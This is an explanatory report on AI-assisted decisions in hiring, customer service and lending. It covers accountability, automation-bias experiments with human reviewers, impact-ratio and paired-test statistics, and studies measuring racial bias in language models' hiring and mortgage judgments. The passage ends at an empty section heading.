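# AI-assisted decisions without human oversight in hiring, customer service and finance: who is accountable for biased or wrong outputs

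## How an AI output comes to stand in for a decision

Employers, lenders and other companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people. Hiring software scores job applicants, chatbots tell customers whether they can have a refund, and credit models estimate how likely a borrower is to fall behind on payments. Lenders have relied on statistical credit scores for decades, but chatbots that run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text, spread through customer service only after 2022. Many of the decisions these systems make or inform are consequential, meaning that they affect a person's access to work, credit, money they are owed or a similar good.

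An AI output usually involves a vendor, which builds or sells the system, and a deploying organisation (the employer, company or lender), which uses it on applicants or customers. Deploying organisations often describe the system as an aid to their staff. But an output can have implicit authority, meaning that it settles a case even though no rule requires it to.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The key finding in its *Recruitment rewired* was that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on decisions in which no human had a meaningful part. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

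### A job application

Screening often begins with yes-or-no questions called "kill questions". The software immediately removes an applicant who answers that she has no right to work in the UK. The ICO's *Key findings* does not count this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without assessing the candidate. Scoring does involve assessment, and employers told the ICO that they had software score CVs, written answers, interview transcripts and performance in behavioural games, mostly before any member of staff had dealt with the applicant in person.

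*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such system, from the vendor pymetrics, worked. The employer picked at least 50 current employees in the role, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how they played a set of online games from how random people in its database played them. Each applicant then played 12 or 16 games, which measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and the model scored their play between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below 0.5 became "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received a "do not recommend". The employer then chose whom to interview, and typically rejected everyone in the "do not recommend" group.

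People could intervene at two points. Before anyone applied, the employer chose which employees to use as models and the vendor built the classifier. After the scoring, a hiring manager could in principle consider any applicant. But the manager saw a label, which some employers preferred as a red, yellow or green marker or as one of five tiers. Nobody was involved between those two points. The applicant played some games and later received a rejection, and could not tell whether a person had looked at her application.

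### A customer's question

Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's chatbot whether she can return a coat within 30 days. In a common design, software searches the retailer's documents for passages that resemble the question and passes them to a language model, along with standing instructions about tone and permitted topics. The model generates a reply, which appears on her screen a few seconds later. The answer is yes, although the retailer's policy allows only 14 days. She buys the coat and sends it back on day 20, and the returns department refuses the refund.

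Staff chose the documents, wrote the instructions and settled which questions should go to a human, but nobody saw this reply before the shopper did. A supervisor might find it later in a sample of transcripts, or when she complains. Some companies instead have the model draft replies for a human agent, who reads each draft alongside the question and can correct it before sending. This shopper sees the answer on the retailer's own website, perhaps above a line of small print about possible errors. Nobody at the retailer decided to promise her 30 days, but she acted on the promise, much as a passenger did in a dispute with Air Canada that a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024.

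### A loan application

Fannie Mae, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, supplies those lenders with a statistical risk system called Desktop Underwriter (DU). According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), a loan officer enters the borrower's details, obtains a credit report and submits the file. DU weighs the risk factors against each other and returns a findings report with a recommendation and a list of remaining steps. The underwriter, the employee who judges the risk of the loan, typically reads this report first.

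On paper, the human has a large role. The lender must decide whether to approve or decline the loan, confirm that the data were accurate, and look for damaging or contradictory information that Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system, did not analyse. Fannie Mae gives the example of a foreclosure in the credit report that DU failed to detect. The underwriter has the whole file and may approve or decline against DU's recommendation. The borrower sees an offer or a refusal. If a US lender refuses her, it must send an adverse action notice stating its reasons.

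Other lending has no underwriter at this stage. Upstart, a US company whose platform serves lenders offering personal, car and home equity loans, stated in a 2026 press release that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. This self-reported figure doesn't show how many refusals a person reviews, because it covers only loans.

### Where the authority comes from

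A cut-off gives a score more weight than the number itself justifies. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.05 are both marked "do not recommend", and a manager who works from the recommended list sees neither. The manager can notice when a recommended applicant interviews badly, but not when the tool screens out a good one. The tool will therefore tend to look accurate to the manager even if it rejects many people who would have done the job well.

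A lender can sometimes override a warning from DU, but doing so takes more work and leaves the lender with more risk. When DU returns "Refer with Caution", meaning that a loan carries too much risk, the lender cannot sell the loan to Fannie Mae as a DU loan. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) tells the lender to recheck the data, look for facts outside the submission, examine the credit report, investigate any extenuating circumstances behind serious credit problems, and resubmit if the data have changed. If the recommendation stands, the lender may still assess the borrower by hand, where the type of loan allows it. But the loan then does not qualify for a limited waiver of certain "representations and warranties", the promises a lender makes to Fannie Mae about the quality of what it sells. These burdens may be justified, since the flagged loans are riskier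 on average, but they give a busy lender a motive to let the recommendation stand.

When a hiring manager relies on an AI summary of an interview, part of the decision is made when the summary is written. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who use generative AI. Though the recruiters mostly felt in control, one of them has a program record and summarise each interview and passes the summary to the hiring manager. The full transcript is available, but the recruiter called it "very uncommon" for anyone to review it. The manager then chooses between candidates using a summary that usually no one has checked against the interview. If it omits an applicant's best answer, the manager has no reason to suspect it.

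The volume of applications also limits how much time a recruiter can spend on each one. Positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each. At two minutes per application, one recruiter would need about 80 hours, or two full working weeks, to review the applications for one vacancy. A recruiter with only one eight-hour day would have about 12 seconds for each. In the ICO's example, a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 trainee roles, which would take about 333 hours to review at two minutes each.

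If the recruiter reads only the 58.2% of applications that the model recommends, the 80 hours fall to about 47. The 33 hours saved are the time she would have spent on the applications it did not recommend. She cannot give those the same reading and keep the saving, which is why the ICO found the tension between efficiency and human involvement most noticeable when employers were rejecting candidates. A low score becomes final when nobody has time to review the application, but low-ranked people do get through when there are fewer applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which employers shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of the ranking.

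A chatbot reply needs none of these mechanisms because it goes straight to the person it affects, with no later stage where an employee could disagree with it.

### No review, nominal review and effective review

It helps to ask what would have happened without the person involved. Asking only whether a human took part is too coarse, because a click counts as taking part.

With no review, the output takes effect without anyone looking at the case, as with the shopper's chatbot. With nominal review, a human signs off, but the outcome would almost always be the same without them. With effective review, a human who has the time, information and power to change the outcome examines the case, and sometimes does change it.

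The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives one example of nominal human review and one of effective review. In the first, a manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the candidates marked green, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the second, a recruiter reviews every score, profile and set of responses, and weighs them with other material such as CVs before deciding. Both people have access to the candidates' answers and make the final click, but the ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated and the recruiter's decisions as human.

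Its test is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. People who helped configure the scoring model do not meet that test, because they did that work long before the candidate applied. UK law has only two categories, not the three distinguished above, so it treats nominal review as no review. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) notes that a decision counts in law as automated decision-making if it lacks meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to had classed their own decisions as falling outside that definition, usually because a manager selected the candidates by hand.

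Applicants in the same hiring round can receive different levels of review. The same manager may read a candidate rated green carefully and only glance at one rated red. If the employer describes its process based on how it treats successful applicants, the description will be accurate for them but wrong for everyone else.

A low override rate can mean that review is nominal, or that a careful reviewer is checking a very good system and seldom needs to change anything. Reviewers with plenty of time may still miss errors, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Inserting cases where the output is known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches is a better test than measuring override rates or review time.

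### Biased outputs and false outputs

The chatbot's reply offering 30 days was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models generate text that is probable given their training and input, and probable text can be wrong yet read as smoothly as correct text. One case is enough to establish this error, because anyone with the reply and the returns policy can compare them.

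Bias in a hiring score is harder to see. If an applicant is rejected with a score of 0.43, no document lists her true score to check that number against. The rejection looks the same whether she was unlucky, she was poorly suited to the job, or the model marks down people like her. Only a comparison of many applicants can show that one group fares worse than another, and she can't make that comparison because the employer or the vendor holds the other applicants' results.

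US law calls it disparate impact when a practice disadvantages a protected group, such as a racial group or women, without a stated intent to do so. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that, under the federal employment statute, a plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

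A paired test partly avoids the need for a large number of cases. An auditor shows a model the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name. If the results differ, this suggests that the detail affected the outcome. But the auditor needs access to the model, and language models can give different answers to identical input, so a difference within a single pair may be due to chance.

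A program's outputs can also be both wrong and biased. For example, a program that summarises interviews might garble the answers of applicants with a certain accent more often than those of other applicants. A reviewer can confirm each error by checking the summary against the recording, but can detect the bias only by counting the errors in each group.

### The impact ratio

The usual measure of such a gap is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning under its "four-fifths rule".

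Suppose an employer's software selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 60 of 160 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

A gap of that size could still be luck. Bommasani and colleagues check for this with a standard test that asks how large the gap is compared with the variation one would expect if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. The test first pools the groups: 160 of 360 applicants were successful, a rate p of 0.444. With s for the selection rates and n for the numbers of applicants, the formula is

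z = (s_B − s_A) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

The numerator is 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125 and the denominator is about 0.053, so z is about −2.4. By convention, a value further from zero than 1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that extreme less than 5% of the time. The example narrowly fails both tests. With four more selections from group B, the ratio would rise to 0.8 and z would be −1.9, so it would pass both.

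The two tests catch different things, as the same calculation with other numbers shows.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 60 of 160 | 0.75 | −2.4 |
| 10 of 20 | 6 of 16 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | −7.1 |

The ratio is just as bad in the small sample, but the gap there could easily be due to chance. The gap in the large sample can't be due to chance, but it is too small to violate the four-fifths rule. Even so, group B would have had 500 more selections at group A's rate.

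The result also depends on which applicants the calculation includes. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. It could still recommend men and women at the same overall rate. US guidance calls for comparing the rates job by job, which would reveal the gap.

The EEOC may withdraw that guidance. In July 2026 it listed the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule among those it intends to rescind, with final action projected for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the statute in place, as the National Law Review points out. The ratio would also still be usable as a statistic.

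### The question of accountability

Being accountable for an output means owing the person it harmed an explanation, a correction or compensation. In each of the three cases, several people contributed to the result, but none of them clearly decided it. The hiring manager rejected the applicant because of a red label, without forming a view of them. The employer bought the tool and chose the employees it should imitate, while the vendor built the model that produced the score. Contracts and guides sometimes assign the duty in advance. Fannie Mae, for example, tells lenders that they alone are responsible for complying with the law when they use DU. Such a clause divides responsibility between two companies, but it doesn't establish whether the organisation must answer to a refused borrower, a rejected applicant or the shopper with the coat for a biased or false output when no one on its staff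 examined the case, or when someone approved the output without looking at the case.

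## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

A manager who approves hiring scores protects an applicant only if she notices when a score is wrong. Company records rarely show how often managers notice, because nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have done the job well. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers or plant the wrong recommendations themselves, so they can count how many errors a reviewer catches and how many correct recommendations the same reviewer overturns.

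### Automation bias in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began with aviation. By the 1990s, computers handled much of the navigation and fault detection in aircraft, and psychologists wanted to know whether crews still checked the computers' output. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants manage a simulated flight, some with a computer that monitored the systems and suggested what to do and others without one, and compared how many errors each group made.

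Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes one such experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others. The students knew that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map could not.

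Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls this an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An underwriter makes one if she overlooks a foreclosure that the automated system missed. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

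These students did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. The aid helped them overall, since they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. But it also led them to make mistakes that the unaided students almost never made.

### Passing on a hiring tool's bias

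Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether reviewers carry a hiring tool's racial bias into their own decisions. The usable data covered 1,526 screening scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States, who were recruited through an online platform. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, half high-paid (such as construction manager) and half low-paid (such as housekeeper).

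In each scenario a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Their names, all male, and their membership of student and heritage associations signalled their race. A separate panel had rated the work histories, and the researchers used the four with the most similar ratings for each job, so these candidates were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios, participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always picked two of one race and one of the other.

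The AI was simulated. Each participant first screened candidates without any recommendations, and then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The neutral tool recommended one candidate of each race. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates, or reversed them. The severely biased tool recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The results for the well-paid jobs were:

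| Recommendations | How often the tool favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI or with a neutral tool. With a moderately biased tool, their choices matched its preferences so closely that the remaining difference could be chance. They resisted a severely biased tool slightly, but still favoured the recommended race about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs, which is the widely quoted figure, and about 85% of the time for badly paid jobs.

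A low opinion of the tool gave participants little protection against its bias. When a severely biased tool recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI. Participants who said the advice was unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, such as White men in high-status jobs, but by 49.3% when it contradicted the stereotype. They may have recognised only the familiar pattern as bias.

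The 90% figure may not hold in a recruitment department. Participants did not have to be recruiters, and the largest group, 39%, reported only a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people. They also had nothing to lose by following the tool. If four candidates are equally good, a recommendation is a reasonable tie-breaker, and a participant who sees one batch of CVs has little chance of learning that the tool always breaks ties the same way. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that bias passes through a reviewer when candidates are close, but it doesn't establish that a reviewer would reject a clearly better applicant because the tool recommended it.

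### When the reviewer can be wrong

An earlier hiring experiment used choices that had right answers. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed online workers eight real professional biographies with the job titles removed and asked them to pick the four people who belonged to a given occupation. The other four came from a similar occupation, so a worker might have to separate surgeons from physicians. Some workers had recommendations from a deep neural network, some from a simpler model that weighs individual words, and some from a program that chose at random. The screen looked the same in every case.

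Depending on the occupation, workers accepted 70% to 81% of the simple model's wrong recommendations, 50% to 66% of the neural network's, and 56% to 67% of the random program's. But workers without advice misclassified 39% to 48% of the biographies, so workers with advice would have made many of these mistakes anyway. Researchers overstate the damage wrong advice does if they count only how often people follow it, and not how many people get the same case right on their own.

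The effect on gender bias depended on the model. Unaided workers identified female paralegals and teachers more reliably than male ones, and with the neural network's help these gaps were no longer significant. With the simple word-based model, the gap for paralegals grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, and a 16-point gap in favour of men appeared for surgeons. Peng and colleagues suggest that people follow this model more because its choices are easier to understand, but they did not test this. Whatever the reason, employers can't assume that human reviewers will either reduce or increase a tool's bias.

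The result that differs most from Wilson and colleagues' comes from a legal task, reviewing default judgments, in which a court rules for the claimant because the other side has not responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court on a language-model assistant that checks debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. One requirement might be that the papers prove the date of the debtor's last payment. The assistant marks each requirement as satisfied or not and cites the passages it relied on.

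The experiment randomly divided 66 law students into a group with the assistant and a group without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Average accuracy across the seven requirements was 88.4% for unaided students, 92.7% for the assistant alone, and 93.7% for students with the assistant. The aided students were also about 26% faster. Aided students accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have caught, but few for any requirement, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

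Several features of this task probably helped the law students. They could check whether a payment date was in the file, whereas nothing in the four matched CVs in Wilson and colleagues' experiment could prove the tool wrong. They could also click from the recommendation to the evidence, and they had more time than the court's own research attorneys, who spend an average of four minutes on a case. Every aided student saw citations along with the recommendations, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

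Assisted review should also be compared with actual human review rather than an ideal, because a hurried person can give nominal review to paper files as easily as to scores on a screen. Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 92 past requests for default judgment, all of which the court had granted, and found that 6 had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

Debt collection is the closest these experiments come to finance. None of them had loan officers review credit recommendations, so their results apply to lending only by analogy.

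### Professional recruiters

Recruiters might do better than online volunteers or students. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and pick the applicants with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested the applicants' mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the correct answer for each one. Recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy.

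Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and their instructions told them which. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. Adding the estimated effect of each kind of advice to the results of the recruiters who worked alone gives these figures:

| Accuracy of the advice | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
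|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application and did at least as well as those with the better one. Dell'Acqua concludes that good advice can lull people into not checking. The difference in time is clear, but the difference in accuracy, 75% against 74%, could easily be chance. It approaches statistical significance only on a second measure that also accounts for recruiters' confidence.

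The paper explains the pattern with a mathematical model in which checking costs effort. A machine gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1. If p is the share of candidates who are good and a is the machine's precision, the reviewer should believe that a candidate is good with probability

P = s^(a−1) p / [s^(a−1) p + (1 − s)^(a−1) (1 − p)]

When a is 1, the signal carries no information and P equals p. As a rises, P moves towards 0 or 1. The reviewer can spend effort C to examine the candidate properly, which always reveals the right answer. She does so only when P is between C and 1 − C, because otherwise she is already sure enough to decide without it.

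Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, so that she examines a candidate unless she is at least 90% sure. Setting a at 2, 3 and 5 gives:

| Machine's accuracy on its own | Candidates she examines | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 10% | 0.7% |

Improving the machine from 75% to 87.5% makes the final decisions worse, because the reviewer stops examining many candidates before the machine is good enough to work without her. A much better machine more than makes up for her inattention.

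The model's weak point is its assumption that examining a candidate always reveals the truth. In the experiment, recruiters who worked without advice were right only 72% of the time. The model also allows human effort only to improve on the machine's accuracy, but recruiters advised by the 85% accurate tool reached 74%, which is worse than if they had followed every recommendation.

Collins (2024) makes this objection in *Human-AI collaboration* and argues that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the percentage. They said the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have affected how hard the recruiters worked.

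Collins's remedy depends on knowing how accurate the tool is. That was possible here because the survey had measured mathematical ability, the only thing that mattered. An employer choosing a nurse or a sales manager has no such measure to check the tool against, and a tool that predicts past hiring decisions well may repeat the mistakes in those decisions.

### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, f the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer follows, and o the share of right recommendations that she overrides. If each decision is a simple yes or no, the final error rate is

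E = wf + (1 − w)o

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 applicants and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer follows 80 of the wrong recommendations and corrects the other 20. She also overrides 3% of the 900 right ones, which adds 27 errors. The final total is 107 errors, or 10.7%, slightly worse than the tool's 10% on its own.

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces:

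w(1 − f) > (1 − w)o

In this example she would have to catch more than 27 of the 100 wrong recommendations, or override fewer than about 2.2% of the right ones. Other values give very different results:

| Wrong recommendations (w) | Wrong ones followed (f) | Right ones overridden (o) | Final error rate | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 3% | 10.7% | Slightly worse |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% | Better |
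| 10% | 50% | 3% | 7.7% | Better |
| 30% | 80% | 3% | 26.1% | Better |
| 2% | 80% | 3% | 4.5% | More than twice as many errors |
| 2% | 0% | 3% | 2.9% | Still worse |

A reviewer who improves the results of a poor tool can worsen those of a very accurate one. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who corrects all of them but also overrides 3% of the right ones introduces more errors than she removes.

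Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode far more than 3% of right recommendations. They rejected about 15% of the almost perfect tool's recommendations, and nearly every one of those overrides was a mistake. With the 85% tool, their final error rate was about 26%. If they corrected none of the tool's mistakes, those mistakes account for 15 points, and the other 11 came from overriding right recommendations. That makes o at least about 12%. If they corrected all the mistakes, all 26 points came from overriding right recommendations, and o was about 30%.

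The law students were wrong slightly less often than their assistant, 6.3% of the time compared with 7.3%. They caught most of its mistakes, so following wrong recommendations accounted for less than 3.7 percentage points of their error rate. The remaining errors, at least 2.6 points, came from overriding correct recommendations. Even these well-prepared reviewers therefore overrode about 3% of the assistant's correct answers.

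The formula gives all errors equal weight, but employers may consider some worse than others. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations reject suitable applicants and 40 let unsuitable ones through. A manager who reads only the recommended applications may improve the quality of hires by correcting some of the 40, but she can't correct any of the 60 wrongful rejections. The total number of errors also doesn't show whether most of the 60 rejected applicants came from one racial group.

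An employer that wants to know whether its review works needs to measure both f and o. Planting errors measures only f, and a reviewer who overrides every recommendation would catch them all. The test must therefore also include recommendations that the employer knows are right.

### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce over-reliance tell reviewers to be careful. The simplest versions did not work in Skitka's second flight experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an unreliable aid like the one described above. Some were told they could verify its instructions, some were told they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

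Training students about the errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, which is still more than 40%. An order to verify, the on-screen prompt and a second person each produced no significant reduction. None of the measures reduced omission errors. An employer that adds a line telling managers to use their own judgement, or asks a colleague to countersign, is relying on measures that failed in this test.

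Making people answerable for the result had a less clear effect. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias* and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This comparison was made after the experiment, between groups that were not randomly assigned, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The study gives little reason to expect that naming a manager as responsible will by itself make her a better reviewer.

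Wilson and colleagues tested a form of bias training by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening candidates and others take it afterwards. The test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias, measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status. Participants who took it first selected candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job about 13% more often. This is best treated as a promising trend, because the order of the tasks had a statistically significant overall effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from thinking about stereotypes just beforehand. The experiment took place in a single session and did not test whether the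 effect would last.

Explanations are a popular remedy, and the type of explanation seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which explaining the model's reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes. They also cite work in which explanations that pointed to checkable evidence reduced over-reliance, which is why they built their assistant around citations. In hiring, this would mean linking a summary's claim about an applicant to the relevant moment in the interview recording. Citations would help less with a score for "risk-taking", since no passage in the application proves or disproves it.

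Warnings about bias are harder to evaluate. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole in cases based on real criminal records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, which was not a significant reduction. The researchers designed the recommendations to be right only half the time.

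Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on White candidates was 26.6 percentage points when deciding alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the AI and the chart. But each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Participants with no racial bias, who were right 60% of the time for both groups, would show average gaps of roughly 28, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers harmless, but chance alone would produce a decline about as large as the one they found, so the experiment is weak evidence that such charts make decisions fairer.

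Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice is appealing because it gives them a view of their own to compare with the advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) used this order. Online participants made a prediction about a defendant awaiting trial, and a program then determined whether to show them an algorithm's risk assessment. One version showed the assessment only when it predicted that the algorithm would be more accurate than the participant. A comparison group made the same predictions and received no advice. Because all these groups predicted first, comparing them tests when to offer advice, not whether deciding first protects people from bad advice. A direct test would give the same recommendations to one group before they decide and to another group afterwards.

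Deciding first would also take up most of the time that the software saves, since a recruiter would have to read every application before seeing its score.

Another option is to have AI conduct interviews instead of recommending whom to hire. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, together with a standardised test, and made all the hiring decisions. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, which professional recruiters had not forecast, although more offers are not necessarily better or fairer ones. The firm automated a large part of its hiring, but its recruiters assessed what applicants had said and had no AI recommendation to review.

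## Tests of language models for bias in hiring and lending

Reviewers often fail to correct a tool's bias, so the harm to applicants depends heavily on how biased the tool is. Researchers measure this bias by giving language models CVs or loan files and comparing the answers for different groups. In every test described here, the researchers wrote the prompts, and nobody gained or lost a job or a loan as a result. An employer or lender that words its request differently, or buys a product built around the same model, may get different results.

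### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers ideally start with real cases, such as mortgage applications from public records. They copy each case, change one detail in the copy, and have the model judge the two versions separately under the same instructions. They then count the pairs in which the answers differ.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in whether the applicant's neighbourhood is mostly White or mostly minority:

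| | White version refused | White version approved |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version refused | 400 | 120 |
| Minority version approved | 60 | 420 |

The 820 pairs with matching answers don't show a preference either way. In the other 180, the model refused only the minority version 120 times and only the White version 60 times. If the neighbourhood made no difference, these pairs would split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split. With b for the pairs refused only in the minority version and c for those refused only in the White version, the statistic is

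(b − c)² / (b + c) = (120 − 60)² / (120 + 60) = 3,600 / 180 = 20

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 20 less than once in 100,000 tests.

The size of the gap is b − c divided by the total number of pairs, which here is 60 / 1,000, or 6 percentage points. The statistic doesn't measure this, since the same 120 and 60 among 100,000 pairs would still give a statistic of 20, but a gap of only 0.06 percentage points.

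A model that treats two groups almost equally on average can also give individual applicants different results depending on their names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in a Black or White name. For both Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b, the pairs favouring one group outnumbered those favouring the other by only 39. But Llama gave the two applicants different answers in 895 pairs, and GPT-oss did so in 2,803, nearly 12% of the total. Some of these differences may be random, and running each application several times would help to identify them.

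### Mortgage applications with a different neighbourhood

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran a paired test on real mortgage applications from 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Lenders had refused all of these applications, which came from neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers matched each application with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The model assessed the application once with the original neighbourhood's figures and once with the White neighbourhood's. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) stayed the same.

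Four small open models, which anyone can download and run, judged both versions in each of 8,373 pairs under four prompts, making 267,936 decisions in total. One prompt was plain, and the other three added instructions against bias.

With the plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. A version of Llama trained for finance did so in 13, Qwen2.5-7B in 11, and Mistral-7B in only two, where the refusal rates differed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

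The largest gap was for the 373 applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Llama-3.1-8B refused 204 of the minority versions (54.7%) and 127 of the White versions (34.0%), a difference of 77, or 20.6 percentage points. The number of pairs in which it refused only the minority version (b) or only the White version (c) can't be calculated from these totals. But b can be at most 204 and c at most 127, so McNemar's statistic is at least 77² / 331, or about 18.

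The gaps may well be smaller in a real lender's system. The prompt contained no credit score, savings or employment history, so the models had little information besides the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the gaps. The prompt also stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, so the test did not measure what a model would infer from an address. Because the sample consisted entirely of refused applications, the test provides little evidence about how the models treat strong borrowers.

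### Unequal reasons for the same refusal

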